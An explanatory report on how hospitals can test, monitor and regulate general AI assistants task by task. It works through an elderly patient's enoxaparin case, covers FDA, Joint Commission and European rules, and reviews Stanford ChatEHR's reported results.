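*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals should use formal statistical tests, not impressions, to decide when a system has got worse. A simple example shows why this is hard. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 5%, and staff check 50 outputs a month and investigate if they find six or more errors. A model with an error rate of exactly 5% will trigger an investigation in about 4% of months, which gives a 37% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the check will detect it in only 38% of months.

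Larger samples help with both problems, but someone has to label them, and the same paper lists the shortage of labels as an open problem. A hospital could also take a second sample before it stops using the model for a task. A severe error should lead to an immediate review instead.

Staff can also monitor signals that take less effort to collect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests tracking clusters of cases in which clinicians override the system, near-misses and the time people take to process an output. It also recommends reviews at fixed intervals and after incidents or software updates. Shah and colleagues add that hospitals should record how often users open the source documents, because users may check less as they get used to the tool.

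A hospital needs a plan for withdrawing a tool, since staff may have come to depend on it. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends preparing the plan in advance and covering the possibility that the supplier goes out of business. For a changing system that the hospital can't monitor, the paper suggests a "sunset" clause, under which permission expires after a short period unless the system passes its tests again.

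### The four tasks for one patient

For our 80-year-old patient, an invented hospital might reach these decisions:

| Task | Local test | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: find any earlier bleeding in her whole record | Patients with and without a known bleed, including some whose bleed appears only in a scanned letter | Very low for a false "not documented", which users can hardly notice | Allow, if the answer links to its source and states which documents the software searched |
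| Summarisation: prepare her history for the admitting physician | Long records, with key facts that clinicians listed beforehand | Very low for a missing bleed or allergy, higher for minor details | Allow as an introduction to the record, but not as the only basis for prescribing |
| Calculation: estimate her creatinine clearance by Cockcroft–Gault | Comparison with a pharmacist's results, with many patients close to 30 mL/min | Close to zero, because a wrong result looks like a right one | Block answers from memory; allow a tested program that displays its inputs |
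| Drafting: reply to her question about ibuprofen | Real messages, with errors counted after the clinician's edits | Very low for advice on drugs, higher for appointments | Allow for appointments; hold back drug advice until a test shows that clinicians catch the errors |

Task-level results measure each task separately, but a decision about a patient's enoxaparin combines several. The software has to find the latest creatinine, calculate the patient's kidney function and put the result in a note. If these steps succeed 97%, 99% and 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three succeed in only about 91% of cases. A hospital that allows the software to perform all three steps should therefore test the full sequence as a single task.

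Ruhrberg Estévez et al. (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests of these agents should cover the safety of the process as well as the final output.

### What regulators and accreditors ask

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, applies the exclusion to "software functions", a unit much closer to a task than to a product. Under the law, a function is exempt if it

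- does not analyse medical images or signals
- displays or analyses medical information
- supports a health professional's decisions, not a patient's
- lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth criterion in full, including the requirement that the software not be intended for professionals to rely primarily on its recommendation when they diagnose or treat a patient. For our patient, a function that displays her age, weight, creatinine and the formula would have a good case for meeting this criterion, but one that only recommends reducing her enoxaparin would not. The same assistant could include both functions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) describes a separate legal provision for such mixed products.

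The guidance also covers software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In a webinar, the FDA said it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for functions that give one output where only one is clinically appropriate and that meet the other criteria. This policy is called enforcement discretion.

The guidance doesn't settle how to test a language model, and Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it never specifically mentions artificial intelligence. If a function is exempt, the FDA doesn't ask for evidence that it works. Exemption depends on what the function does and whether a professional can check it, not on how often it is right, so a hospital should not treat exemption as a sign of quality.

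#### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risk, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

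The two axes resemble the two considerations in the third step of the procedure. When software places an order by itself, nobody can catch an error, so m is 100%. But the experiment with planted errors showed that human review doesn't guarantee a low m. A framework based only on whether a clinician reviews the output would not account for this.

The discussion paper is not yet a rule. More than 500 comments arrived, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes widely differing advice.

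#### Accreditation

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued the guidance *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health organisations and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool for its intended use and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital. It also recommends reporting AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, so that other hospitals can learn from them.

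The guidance tells hospitals to start planning their monitoring by considering how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs badly. This is sound advice and works for individual tasks. But the guidance then relies on category labels again, recommending more frequent checks for clinical decision tools and saying periodic checks are enough for administration and documentation. The AI scribe that recorded a non-existent aspirin allergy was a documentation tool, and its error could have affected treatment years later.

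The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary AI certification for healthcare organizations. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the program doesn't validate or certify individual products. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it doesn't assess appropriate uses either. A certificate therefore shows that a hospital has a process for overseeing AI, but patients can't infer from it that the hospital's assistant calculates doses correctly.

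#### Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires evidence for a product's "intended purpose", the use the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and advertising. A general assistant sold without a medical purpose may therefore fall outside the regulation even if staff use it to calculate doses.

Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, software that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but software that also summarises with generative AI is likely to be one. That distinction fits the evidence, since a transcript is easier to check against the conversation than a summary is.

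None of these rules obliges a hospital to produce separate results for every task that its staff give a general assistant.

### Whether this is workable for a general assistant

Many people would call such a requirement impossible to meet. Shah and colleagues write that no set of benchmarks can anticipate everything people will do with a chat interface. Testing all 849 of Stanford's tasks on 100 cases each, at ten minutes per case, would take 14,150 hours, or about eight years of one clinician's full-time work. The hospital would have to repeat the testing for every new model.

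The objection is right that testing everything in advance is impractical, but it is less convincing as an argument for approving the assistant as a whole, because there are several ways to reduce the amount of testing.

A hospital can begin by testing the most common tasks. Summaries and record review made up 58% of requests at Stanford. Each covers many narrower tasks, but a few dozen tests would probably cover a large share of use. Staff can also turn a frequent request into an automation with its own test set, and Stanford's staff already use the chat to try out queries for such automations. The hospital can later sort the logs of the remaining requests by task and test any task that becomes common or gets bad ratings. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes plans to build evaluation tools based on MedHELM into ChatEHR.

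One weakness of sorting the logs afterwards is that the first patients have already received care. The method also works badly for rare, dangerous tasks. If physicians ask for a dose calculation once in a thousand requests, a 10% sample of Stanford's 23,633 responses would contain about two.

The software could recognise requests for such tasks before answering, and either pass them to a tested program or refuse them. This would need a fairly reliable classifier. Clinicians disagreed with Stanford's sorting for about a quarter of requests, though deciding whether a request involves a calculation should be easier than choosing among hundreds of tasks. The software could also err on the side of caution, since sending the calculator a question that doesn't need it does little harm.

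That leaves many uncommon requests that nobody has tested. A hospital can either block them or accept the risk and tell users which tasks it has tested. Blocking them would make an open chat much less appealing and might drive staff to public chatbots, which have no access controls or logs the hospital can inspect. Allowing them is defensible if the answers link to their sources and the software can't act on the answers by itself. But training alone is a weak safeguard, because users who know they should verify an answer often don't.

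### Results from live use

Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026. It also reports that automated screening for infections after surgery reduced the number of charts staff had to review by 40%, and that an automated tool for sorting referrals cut the backlog at a contact centre from five days to two. Stanford's chief information officer told VentureBeat that emergency physicians in an early pilot of the chat spent 40% less time reviewing charts when they handed over patients.

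These figures come from the people who built or run the system, and they measure work rather than patients' health. Even when clinicians agreed with a suggestion, it was often not carried out. Of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as possible candidates for inpatient hospice care, 20% got a referral, and half of the confirmed surgical patients saw the specialist team the software proposed. There may have been good reasons in many cases, such as a patient's own wishes.

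The financial estimates are even weaker. Shah and colleagues value the time saved by the chat at about $2.2 million a year, based on 100 daily users making three queries each. They assume that every query saves ten minutes, but they did not measure this. If the true figure were three minutes, the value would fall to about $660,000. Time spent checking the answers would reduce it further.

Evidence from other live systems is similar. Griot and colleagues report sustained use in Brussels. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study at several hospital systems that measured clinicians' time and the number of visits. None of these results shows whether patients had fewer complications or lived longer.

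Individual cases suggest that patients sometimes benefit. At Stanford, pathologists had applied almost 70 stains to a lymph node sample without identifying the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital in the patient's record, which helped a specialist make a definite diagnosis. But people remember and report such successes, whereas nobody may ever notice a diagnosis that the software missed.

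A hospital could get better evidence by introducing the model for one task on some wards before others and comparing an outcome closely linked to it. For the calculation in our patient's case, the hospital might first compare the share of patients with poor kidney function who receive too much enoxaparin, and then the number who bleed. Wrong doses are more common than bleeds, so a difference in dosing would show up sooner and in a smaller trial.
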